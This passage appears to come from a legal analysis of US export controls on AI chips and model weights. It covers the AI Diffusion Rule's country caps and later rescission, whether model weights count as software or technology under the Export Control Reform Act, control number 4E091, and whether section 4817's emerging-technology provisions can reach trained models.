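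BIS cited section 4812 and all sixteen powers in section 4813(a) as its authority for the rule, and section 4821(a) for issuing it without first taking comments. It gave exporters four months to prepare, pointing to the Act's call for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

BIS's main reason for licensing sales to friendly countries was that chips do not always stay with the first buyer. It cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. With a worldwide requirement, BIS would be able to see where chips were going and attach conditions to the riskier sales. It thought some risk of theft or diversion remained even after it had vetted a buyer in an allied country with strong export controls.

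BIS's earlier controls restricted even small numbers of chips for China because the Chinese military could use them. This rule targeted large clusters anywhere that could train the most advanced models. BIS expected those models to help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It set the allowances for national operators about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought training such models would need.

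BIS wanted other countries to keep access to AI. Their companies could still train less advanced models, and their citizens could still use American hosted models, on which the rule placed no new restrictions. BIS estimated that the whole system would add only about 800 submissions, presumably because it expected most trade to go through the exceptions.

### Does the Act allow a worldwide allocation system?

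The license requirement itself has a strong basis in the Act. Congress put no geographic limit on the power in section 4812 or on the Secretary's authority under section 4813(a)(5) to require licenses. Section 4811(1) allows controls on items that would add significantly to the military potential of "any other country or combination of countries", if the result would harm American security. That wording doesn't exclude friendly countries. A nearly worldwide requirement also had precedent, since the Regulations have long required a license to send some items, such as certain night-vision equipment, everywhere except Canada.

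The country caps are harder to defend. None of the sixteen powers mentions quotas. BIS could answer, probably correctly, that the caps were only a policy for deciding applications, since an agency that can refuse a license can announce in advance when it will. But such a policy should have some connection to the risk an application poses, and a uniform cap had little. A Swiss hospital group that applied after Switzerland reached its cap of 790 million TPP would have faced a policy of denial however secure its data center was.

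Several paragraphs of section 4811 also count against the rule:

- Paragraph 1 allows controls only as far as necessary. Opponents could argue that BIS should have enforced its 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries better before licensing everyone else.
- Paragraph 3, which ties national security to American technological leadership and competitiveness, also tells the government to avoid harming that leadership.
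- Paragraph 5 calls for coordination with other countries' controls and describes multilateral controls as the most effective.
- Paragraph 6 says that the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific American interests, and that they generally work less well when foreign sources widely supply the same item.

BIS had an answer to most of these objections. It relied on the leadership language itself, arguing that the United States would stay ahead if the largest clusters were at home or in partner countries, and that universal status would help American cloud companies expand abroad. The warning in paragraph 6 had less force because foreign companies did not widely supply chips as good as Nvidia's in early 2025. But the multilateral objection was a good one, because the United States set the caps and its partners had not adopted them, even though BIS relied on those partners'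 own measures against diversion when it chose the eighteen partner countries.

Industry and foreign governments objected mostly on policy grounds. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer, because buyers who reached their limit would look for other suppliers. The European Commission was concerned that the rule restricted some members of the European Union and not others. Only ten of the 27 members were on the partner list, so a company moving H100s from a data center in Germany to one in Poland would have needed an American license or an exception, even though the two countries share a single market. BIS under President Trump later adopted much of this criticism. According to a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency blamed the rule for burdens on companies, "stifled"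 innovation and damaged relations with countries that it had relegated to "second-tier" status.

A challenger might also have invoked the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Rationing computing power among well over a hundred countries could qualify. The government would have replied that Congress deliberately wrote the statute broadly, in a field where courts usually defer more to the President. No court had to decide the question, because BIS never applied the caps.

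The Act probably allowed the rule, though BIS would have had trouble showing that a uniform cap was necessary. Two administrations cited American leadership in AI, one to justify the limits and the other to drop them, so the Act's paragraph on that leadership is unlikely to settle much in a lawsuit. The change in policy was large. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, with more than eleven times the computing power that the rule would have allowed Poland over three years.

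### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and that it would rescind and replace it. Commerce described the rescission as "announced" in one version of the release and "initiated" in another. The difference mattered legally because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one, and Commerce had not done so.

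BIS was slow to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as a partial rescission, with a more streamlined framework to follow. BIS withdrew the final rule about two weeks after sending it, the same blog reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

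Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove it. Commerce argued that it had done no more than begin a process and describe how it would use its enforcement discretion.

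GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May 12, accepted part of this argument. The planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review. But the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, and GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO contrasted it with a 2023 pause in penalties for student borrowers, whose payments stayed due and whose loans kept accruing interest. Commerce had set aside the chip rule's obligations altogether and told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress.

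BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. The agency removed the worldwide license requirement, on which the caps depended, along with several exceptions and the control number for model weights.

### What an unenforced rule meant for exporters

The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for eighteen months. GAO described it as "legally in effect", and Commerce acknowledged that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that shipped H100s to Poland in August 2025 without a license or an exception therefore violated the Regulations, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

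Some risk remained, because a later administration could try to penalize a shipment from this period. Repealing a rule does not necessarily excuse earlier violations of it, and the government generally has five years to bring a case. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving that a company meant to break the rules.

Such a case would be difficult to win. A criminal conviction under the Act requires a willful violation, which is hard to show when Commerce has publicly said it won't enforce the rule. The company could also argue that it lacked fair notice. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company facing prosecution for polluting a river could defend itself by showing that the government's regulations had misled it. GAO's decision would add little to the government's case, because it does not bind Commerce and Congress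 barred courts from reviewing most questions under the 1996 law.

The more serious uncertainty was about Chinese companies outside China. In 2023, BIS put the license requirement for these buyers in section 744.23 of the Regulations. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into section 742.6 and made it part of the worldwide requirement. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether they still needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

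BIS answered a year later, on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that they did need a license (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise of non-enforcement had never covered it. Data-center operators that were otherwise complying with the Regulations could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". NTD's news report *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips had gone to such buyers in the meantime.

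BIS's position makes sense as policy, but its legal basis was awkward. Only language from the AI Diffusion Rule still required a license for these sales. BIS was enforcing one application of a provision but not the others, and exporters had to learn from a guidance document which one still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note to exporters, advises companies that may have misread the rules to consider reporting themselves to BIS. A company penalized for a sale between the two announcements would have a better fair-notice defense than most, because BIS had created the confusion.

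### What BIS kept and what it added

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the manufacturing exception, which lets companies move chips between factories, packaging plants and warehouses without a license for each step. A company can't use the exception if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or if the finished products are going there.

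BIS also kept the AI Diffusion Rule's change to the foreign direct product rule for chips, which replaced a list of destination countries with the word "worldwide". Morrison Foerster regards that decision as a major development. An advanced chip made abroad with the specified American technology is now subject to the Regulations even when a Taiwanese seller ships it to Germany. The sale usually needs no license, but BIS can restrict what happens to the chip afterward. BIS needs that jurisdiction for its new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, since those data centers can be anywhere.

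BIS replaced worldwide licensing with the earlier requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

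This requirement is easier to defend under the Act than the worldwide one. BIS connected it to a stated risk in named countries, which fits the Act's preference for unilateral controls that protect specific interests. But it is less generous to allies in one respect, because it exempts only American buyers. A German cloud company that wants to put H100s in a Malaysian data center now needs a license, while an American competitor in Malaysia only has to make sure its supplier reports the sale. Both companies could have applied for universal status under the AI Diffusion Rule.

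BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system or restrictions on their exports to the United States. The Act clearly supports new license requirements, but Commerce would need another statute to restrict imports because the Act authorizes controls on exports.

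## Whether model weights are an item the Act can control

The AI Diffusion Rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, under control number 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted that entry in November 2026 as a change of policy. No court had ruled on whether BIS has the power to control weights, and the deletion left that question open. BIS could restore the entry if weights are an "item" under the Act. They probably are, but the argument takes more steps than it does for a chip.

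### The definitions

The Act's three kinds of item are commodities, software and technology, and Congress defined only technology. Under section 4801 of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, technology "includes" information, in tangible or intangible form, "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". The word "includes" leaves some room for other kinds of technology. The information can be for any item, whether or not BIS lists it.

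BIS has its own definitions in section 772.1 of the Regulations:

- **Software** is a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, either directly or after conversion.
- **Technology** is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item.
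- **A commodity** is any article, material or supply that is not software or technology.

BIS defines technology using Congress's word, "necessary", but for most technology entries on the Commerce Control List it uses a narrower word, "required". Technology is required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance that BIS controls. A soldering guide may be necessary for building a military-grade radar, but it is not peculiarly responsible for the radar's range. Information can therefore be technology under the Act and still fall outside the list.

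An ordinary entry such as 4E001 controls technology for developing, producing or using other things on the list. BIS named the model weights themselves in 4E091, so it did not have to meet the narrower test of showing that they were required for something else. The weights still had to qualify as an item under the Act, because an agency can't make something an item by listing it.

### Are weights software?

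The Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations" in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule. That is a fair description of a model's code and weights together. A company that sends a complete, working model to a foreign customer exports software on almost any reading of the word.

A weights file on its own is harder to classify, but it probably isn't software under BIS's definition. It consists mostly of long tables of numbers, and the code contains the instruction to multiply a user's input by them. Similarly, a table of tax rates isn't a program, even though tax software needs one to work.

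The Act leaves room to treat model weights as software because Congress did not define that word. Two models can run on nearly identical code and behave quite differently because of their weights, so training determines much of the behavior that programming determines in conventional software. People also commonly call a whole model software, without distinguishing the weights from the code. However, federal procurement rules exclude databases from "computer software", so the ordinary meaning doesn't clearly extend to a file of numbers.

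### Are weights technology?

BIS classified model weights as technology. It explained at length why it considered them dangerous, but not how they met the definition of technology. Weights meet that definition only if they are information and are necessary for developing, producing or using some item.

It is fairly safe to call model weights information. People can't learn much by reading a trillion numbers, but BIS counts computer-aided design files as technology, and people need a machine to make sense of those too. One objection is that a design file tells someone how to make a thing, while a computer uses weights to perform the task itself. BIS makes a similar distinction for encryption software, which it controls for its "functional capacity" and not for its "informational value". BIS's concerns about weights were mostly about what a model can do, so weights seem more like encryption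 software than like a design file.

It is harder to say what weights are necessary for. The most plausible answer is the complete model. BIS pointed out that a model without trained weights produces meaningless output, and so is unusable. But weights are part of the model, and people don't usually describe part of a machine as information needed to use it. BIS could reply that the item is the code, which is software in its own right. But the same code often works with many sets of weights, so no particular set is necessary.

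Another candidate is a new model that a customer makes by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The original weights are necessary to develop the new model. This argument applies well to a customer who plans to fine-tune the original model, but poorly to one who only wants to run it.

BIS was most concerned about weapons, but the weights of a model that helps someone develop a weapon are a poor fit for the definition. Such a model might make a chemical weapon easier to develop, but it is not necessary, since governments developed chemical weapons long before these models existed. The argument is stronger for specialized models, such as one that steers a drone, because the weights are necessary for using the drone.

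If weights were neither software nor technology, BIS could try calling them a commodity. That would be difficult after *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that digital files for making dental aligners were not "articles" under a tariff law, because articles are material things.

A court would probably accept that weights are technology for using the model they belong to, though this reading stretches the text a little. Congress covered intangible information and chose the open-ended word "includes". If weights were not technology, an exporter could also avoid the Act by sending the code one day and the weights the next.

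### How control number 4E091 worked

The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training and noted that they are also called model weights. It used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not set the threshold lower because companies already stored the weights of models trained with fewer operations around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models.

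BIS explained how to count training operations using a simple network layer with N weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

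Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13), which just reaches the threshold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes, if the weights are closed |
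| 2 trillion | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 | Yes, if the weights are closed |

The formula assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Many developers now build models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and BIS counted the operations a developer performed. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would have needed about 5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 17 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the threshold.

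A training run at the threshold is large but was within reach of the countries whose chip purchases BIS capped. It would take about two months on 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed. That many chips was roughly one capped country's whole allowance through 2027.

#### Who needed a license

BIS required a license to send covered weights to any country. It presumed denial for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and its eighteen listed partners. It reasoned that a thief who obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere, so even one diversion might be impossible to reverse.

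Companies from the United States and the partner countries could usually rely on Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the same exception that covered chips. It let them receive weights anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security conditions. A British company could therefore have kept a covered model in a secure data center in Singapore, while a Singaporean company with equally good security would have faced a presumption of denial.

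BIS also warned American cloud providers about training covered models for the American subsidiaries of companies from outside this group. Training a model in the United States was not itself an export, but the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. BIS told providers to ask about the customer's plans and warned that they could otherwise aid a violation.

#### Models trained abroad

BIS also claimed control over some foreign models through a new version of the foreign direct product rule. It treated a data center as a kind of factory and the chips inside as major components. If the chips were subject to the Regulations and on BIS's list of advanced chips and computers, any covered weights they produced were also subject to the Regulations.

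A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a covered model on its own data, using lawfully purchased H100s, would have needed a U.S. license to give a copy to another company in Abu Dhabi. BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

The claim over foreign developers' model weights was the weakest part of the control. When BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip, it can point to American technology used to make the chip. With weights, the American technology went into the chip, and a foreign developer then used the chip to calculate something new. If that brings the weights under "the jurisdiction of the United States", BIS could make the same claim over technical designs that foreign engineers work out on American chips. BIS's best answer is that nobody could train a model of this size without such chips. But it can reach the same models more safely by attaching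 conditions to chip licenses, as it did in January 2026.

### Why open weights were outside

Section 734.7 of the Regulations contains the exclusion for published information. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone makes it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example by posting it on a public website. The Regulations generally don't require permission to publish, so a developer can take its own weights outside BIS's control by posting them.

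Oddly, this made 4E091 stricter about private transfers than about publication. A developer needed a license to give covered weights privately to one university in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. But the developer could have posted the same weights online without a license, making them available to everyone, including the Chinese military.

BIS defended excluding open-weight models by saying that it knew of none yet trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Small companies and independent researchers could use them, for instance, to build translation tools or study AI safety.

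The Act's definitions do not exempt published information, so the exclusion is BIS's choice. Despite the exclusion, BIS still controls some published encryption software, and in 2020 it extended control to certain files posted online for making firearms with automated machines. It could try to control published model weights in the same way.

Some open-weight models may not count as "published." Meta's Llama licenses, for example, let users pass on the weights only under Meta's terms. A strict reading of "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" would exclude such models. BIS did not resolve this in 4E091, although it generally wrote as if weights were published when anyone could download them.

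#### Fine-tuned and less capable models

BIS extended the exclusion to closed models that developers built from open ones, within a limit. The additional training could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the training operations if that was higher. (In the preamble BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the text of the entry would have governed.)

If a company had privately added 2 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would have passed the threshold, but the company would still have needed no license. If it had added 5 × 10^25, the entry would have covered its version.

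BIS also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model. It reasoned that nobody would steal weights worse than those available for free. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. BIS did not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the control by publishing a strong enough model.

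### The exemption for informational materials

One limit in the Act, section 4813(b), may protect some information. It carries over the exceptions in the 1977 emergency-powers law, the first of which covers personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value". That exception wouldn't help an exporter of weights, which BIS called "valuable intellectual property".

A later exception covers information and informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020, two federal judges blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exception.

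To treat model weights as technology, BIS must call them information, which Congress exempted. But if the exemption covered all information, BIS could not control a blueprint for a missile engine, and Congress plainly meant the Act to cover technology.

Congress dealt with this conflict under the earlier law by withholding the exemption from exports controlled under the Export Administration Act of 1979 for national security, or for foreign policy reasons to promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism. In 2018 it repealed those parts of the 1979 act without updating the exemption's reference to them. A court would most likely apply the reference to similar controls under the new Act, because otherwise the Act would lose much of its power over technology.

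Even then, 4E091 would not clearly have qualified. BIS imposed its worldwide license requirement for "regional stability", which it has traditionally treated as a foreign policy reason rather than a national security one. BIS would therefore have had to show that the control promoted nonproliferation or antiterrorism. It could have pointed to its concern about chemical and biological weapons, but its concern about mass surveillance would not have helped. BIS could reduce this risk by controlling weights for national security reasons in any new entry.

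The exemption would make it harder for BIS to control open weights than secret ones, because a file the public can download is closer to a publication than one a company keeps secret. Whether the Constitution also protects weights as speech is a separate question.

### Five test cases

If model weights are an item, emailing them abroad or uploading them to a foreign server is an export, because the Act covers transmission "in any manner". Uploading is more realistic than emailing for a large model, since a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. In section 734.18, BIS makes an exception for unclassified files with end-to-end encryption that meets its standards, unless the sender intentionally stores them in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. A developer could therefore keep weights encrypted this way on a server in Poland without exporting them.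 If the weights require a license, the developer would need it before giving someone there the key.

The choice between software and technology matters most when a company shares weights with a foreign employee in the United States, because a deemed export must involve technology or source code. If weights are technology, giving that employee a copy is a deemed export. If they are software, it probably isn't, because weights are not source code that a person wrote. Briefly seeing the numbers on a screen would probably not count in either case, since it reveals almost nothing.

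BIS's classification made sharing covered weights with a foreign national in the United States a deemed export, but BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the partner countries. A Chinese engineer on an American developer's permanent staff could have worked with the weights without a license, while a visiting researcher from a Chinese university would have needed one.

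Developers often shrink a model by rounding its weights, a technique called quantization. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. An exporter might argue that the rounded numbers are no longer the values "learned during training". BIS expressly ruled out that argument for models trained abroad, but not for American ones. The argument would probably have failed for American models too, because BIS defined the covered models by how much training they had received, and rounding the weights afterward does not change that.

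Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10^25 operations, 40 percent of them on unpublished text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. BIS would have added the operations used to train the larger model and generate the text to the smaller model's own. The total is above 2.1 × 10^26, so 4E091 would have covered the small model. If the text had accounted for 10 percent or less of the training operations, BIS would have counted only the original 10^25.

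BIS based its new rule for foreign-trained weights on the chips used in training, not on the training data. If a Chinese company had trained a small model in China on chips that were not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the rule would not have covered it, however much the model had learned from an American one.

A model's answer contains none of its weights, so 4E091 did not cover it, but the answer's content can still make it technology. If a model gives a foreign user unpublished instructions for making a controlled missile part, sending those instructions may require a license, as it might if an engineer had written them. Whether letting a foreign customer use the model is itself an export is a separate question.

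### Weights without an entry of their own

Closed weights may still be subject to the Regulations even though BIS deleted 4E091. If weights are an item, those of a general-purpose model now most likely fall under the catch-all label EAR99. A developer in California can then send them to a customer in Germany without a license, but generally not to Iran or to a Chinese military intelligence agency. If weights are not an item, these export restrictions don't apply to them, although section 4812 would still let BIS restrict Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence services.

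## Whether the emerging-technology provisions reach trained models

If a trained model is an item, BIS can control it under the general powers in sections 4812 and 4813, as it did with model weights in January 2025. Congress also wrote a separate section for emerging technologies, 50 U.S.C. 4817, which Commerce cited in June 2026 when it restricted two Anthropic models. Section 4817 includes a procedure that the general powers lack, so it matters whether a trained model falls under that section and whether BIS can use the section without following the procedure.

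Section 4817 grew out of a 2018 overhaul of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. Sponsors of the overhaul first wanted CFIUS to review overseas joint ventures in which American companies share technology. Companies objected, and Congress left the issue to the export control agencies instead. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the result as effectively requiring BIS to lead a regular process for finding and controlling such technologies.

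### How a technology comes under section 4817

Section 4817(a) of the U.S. Code requires the President to set up and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part. Congress defined neither term, but it required that the technology be "essential to the national security of the United States" and not already belong to one of five kinds of "critical technologies" in the law on foreign investment.

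Those five kinds include weapons, certain nuclear equipment, dangerous germs and toxins, and items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls under international agreements or for regional stability. Congress wanted the process to identify technologies that earlier controls had missed.

The second condition creates an odd problem for model weights. BIS listed control number 4E091 for reasons of regional stability, so the weights it covered counted as critical technologies until BIS deleted the entry in November 2026. A developer could argue that section 4817 did not reach those weights in June 2026, even though BIS was not enforcing the entry. The government could answer that it was controlling whole models, which 4E091 did not list. That answer is a little artificial, since the weights are most of what distinguishes one model from another.

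The agencies must draw on public and classified information, CFIUS's own cases and the advice of outside committees. They must also take three things into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread to other countries

Congress required the agencies only to consider these factors, although Cremean treats them as a three-part test. BIS could therefore control a technology even if one factor weighs against it. Suppose an American company's closed model can find software flaws that no foreign model can. A Chinese developer could catch up within months, and a control would cost the company foreign sales that help pay for its research. The agencies could reasonably decide to control the model or not, as long as they considered these points.

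Congress also required the process to "include a notice and comment period", although BIS can usually issue final rules under the rest of the Act without asking for comments.

After the agencies identify a technology under subsection (a), section 4817(b)(1) requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish "appropriate controls" on it. The Secretary can use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license, and can also publish regulations.

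The Secretary sets the level of control after considering likely end uses, end users and the countries to which the United States already restricts exports. The Secretary must at least require a license for exports to countries under a U.S. embargo, including an arms embargo. If the agencies identified a model under these provisions, BIS would generally have to require a license to send it to China, which is under a U.S. arms embargo.

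The State Department must then propose the control to the relevant international group. For most computing technology, this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. If the group has not adopted the proposal after three years, the control does not lapse automatically, but American officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping it. Commerce must also report to Congress and CFIUS on its work under the section at least every 180 days.

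Congress barred BIS from using the section to control the informational materials that the 1977 emergency-powers law protects. It also allowed BIS to waive the license requirement for certain ordinary business dealings, such as contributing to an industry standard or selling a finished item that a company generally offers its customers. A developer that licenses the same model to all its customers could request a waiver for selling a finished item, but BIS would not have to grant it.

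### From the 2018 notice to "Section 1758 technologies"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in November 2018 with a request for comments, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). It listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The artificial intelligence category had 11 examples, including neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing, "AI cloud technologies" and AI chips. BIS asked which specific technologies within these categories were essential to national security and how it should define them, but it imposed no controls.

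The list was much too broad to serve as a control. Its examples included machine translation, which many people already had on their phones. According to Cremean, the public response was negative, and commenters urged BIS to choose specific technologies instead of whole fields.

Implementation was slow. Eric Hirschhorn, who had led BIS under President Obama, suggested in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that Congress might have ordered agencies to find something close to a "null set", a category with nothing in it. A congressional commission on China criticized Commerce for failing to implement the section, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. BIS used the section for some narrow entries, such as an August 2022 control on software for designing chips with a new transistor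 structure, but it did not add a general entry for AI.

#### The satellite-image software

An early Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), required a license to send one kind of AI software to any country except Canada. It covered certain programs that train neural networks to find objects in satellite images and similar data.

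A program fell under the rule only if it had all four of these features:

1. A user can mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, in the images.
2. The program evens out differences in scale, color and rotation among the examples.
3. It trains a neural network to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images.

These requirements left out most general-purpose AI software. They also left out a trained network exported on its own, because it would lack the tools for marking images and for training.

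BIS put the software in 0Y521, a temporary classification created in 2012. The Y stands for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. The classification lasts a year unless BIS extends it, and the government must propose the control to the relevant international group. If BIS has not moved the item to a permanent entry when the classification expires, the item becomes EAR99. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports that BIS extended the software control to January 6, 2022.

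This looks like the sort of control Congress had in mind in section 4817, but BIS did not cite that section. It relied on the Act generally and used the Act's exemption from public comment to make the rule effective immediately. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) commented at the time that the rule did not seem directly tied to the work on emerging technologies.

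#### The end of the distinction

For several years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to decide whether each technology was emerging or foundational. It stopped in May 2022 with *Commerce Control List* (2022), its proposal to control four marine toxins. The toxins occur in nature and so were not obviously emerging, but the methods for making and purifying them were new. BIS said that sorting technologies as emerging or foundational had sometimes delayed controls. It now calls both kinds "Section 1758 technologies", after the relevant section of the 2018 law.

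When it announced the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also said there were "no legal differences between the two terms". That is a fair reading of section 4817, because Congress attached the same conditions and duties to both. BIS therefore does not have to decide whether a model already on sale is still "emerging".

#### Which controls relied on the section

| Date | Action on AI | Main authority |
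|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Request for comments on 14 categories, including AI | Section 4817 |
| January 2020 | License requirement for satellite-image software | The Act generally |
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Controls on advanced chips | The general powers |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091 | Sections 4812 and 4813 |
| January 2026 | Easier license review for some chips bound for China | Sections 4812 and 4813 |
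| June 2026 | Is-informed letter on two hosted models | Section 4817(b)(1) and the Regulations' military-intelligence rule |

BIS had already published permanent entries under the emerging-technology section before the June 2026 letter. The Miami Herald cites an export control expert who called the letter the first use of the power to control emerging technologies, but that can be true only of interim controls.

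BIS probably preferred the general powers because they are easier to use. They cover goods and software as well as technology, and BIS can use them without a comment period or an interagency process to identify the technology. It can also choose which countries to include and does not have to propose the control abroad. Cremean thinks agencies imposed few controls on AI software because most would not have worked. That may be true, but it does not explain why BIS used other sections for the controls it did impose.

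### Can a trained model be a "technology"?

Model weights probably meet the Act's definition of technology, but Congress wrote section 4817 only for "technology," and a complete model, with the code that runs it, is most naturally software. BIS can control software under section 4812, but it needs another argument to control it under section 4817.

On a narrow reading, section 4817 covers only know-how, such as an unpublished method for training models, not the resulting models. Congress used the broader word "items" in section 4812, so it presumably chose "technology" in section 4817 deliberately. In the exceptions, it also distinguished a "finished item" from the "associated technology" that a seller provides with it. A trained model that customers can use seems more like the finished item.

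The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also points out that, in the June 2026 letter, Commerce treated the models as technology without identifying any item that they were necessary to develop, produce or use. The Regulations do mention "models" as a form that technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it can't have been about modern AI.

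The broad reading starts from the phrase "emerging and foundational technologies". In ordinary speech, a drone or an AI system is a technology, and so are the methods for making it. The second condition in section 4817 supports this reading. It excludes weapons, toxins and other physical things that the law on foreign investment already calls critical technologies, and Congress would have had little reason to exclude them if the section covered only know-how.

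BIS has also applied section 1758 to physical items. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), it added four marine toxins to the Commerce Control List and called the change consistent with section 1758. According to the National Law Review, it had earlier identified automated peptide synthesizers, which build short chains of amino acids, as section 1758 technologies.

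BIS's practice is weaker evidence than Congress's wording. BIS justified controlling the toxins partly by citing new methods of making them, and courts have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). But the exclusions are in the statute itself and are hard to explain on the narrow reading.

Section 4817 therefore probably reaches trained models, and the argument is stronger for weights than for complete programs. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". He was writing about the Regulations before the June letter became public, but his point also applies to section 4817. If BIS identified the weights of models with a certain dangerous ability, it would not have to argue that a complete program is technology.

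### Can one company's product be an emerging technology?

Much of section 4817 makes little sense when applied to a single named product. The agencies must consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries, but no foreign company is developing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An advisory committee must look for technologies that may appear over the next five or ten years, but it could hardly search for them by product name. The State Department would have to ask more than 40 governments to add one American company's model to their control lists.

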